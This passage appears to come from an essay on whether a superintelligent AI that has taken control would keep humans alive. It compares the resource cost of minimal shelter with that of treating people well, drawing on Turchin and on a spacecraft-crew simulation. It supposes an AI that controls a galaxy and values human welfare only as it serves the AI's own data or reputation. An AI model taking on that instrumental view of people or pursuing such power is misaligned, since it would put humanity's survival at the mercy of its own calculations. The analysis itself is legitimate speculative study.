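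The inequality leaves out how long people live and whether they are free or happy. These things matter to the AI only if they improve its data or its reputation. Otherwise it would choose the arrangement that provided the benefit using the fewest resources. Ten tons per person, including the walls, air and food supply, is about the weight of an empty city bus.

A minimal arrangement might resemble the crews in Marin and Beluffi's simulation. People in the stable crews could have children only during a window of about eight years, from the early thirties to forty, and only while the ship had room. The program also paired people at random. In a sample of 40,000, people could choose their own partners and have children when they liked. The extra habitat would weigh about as much as a loaded supertanker, which is trivial for an AI that can dismantle planets, but the AI would still need a reason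 to provide it.

Turchin asks for much more than shelter: that the AI spend a millionth of its resources on treating humanity well. For an AI that ruled one galaxy, that would be the energy of 100,000 stars, about 60,000 times what it would lose from a month's delay. With the same invented benefit of 1% of everything and a one in a billion risk from humans, *q* would have to be about 1 in 10,000 to justify this, compared with 1 in 10 million for shelter alone. An AI could therefore have enough reason to keep people alive but not enough to treat them well.
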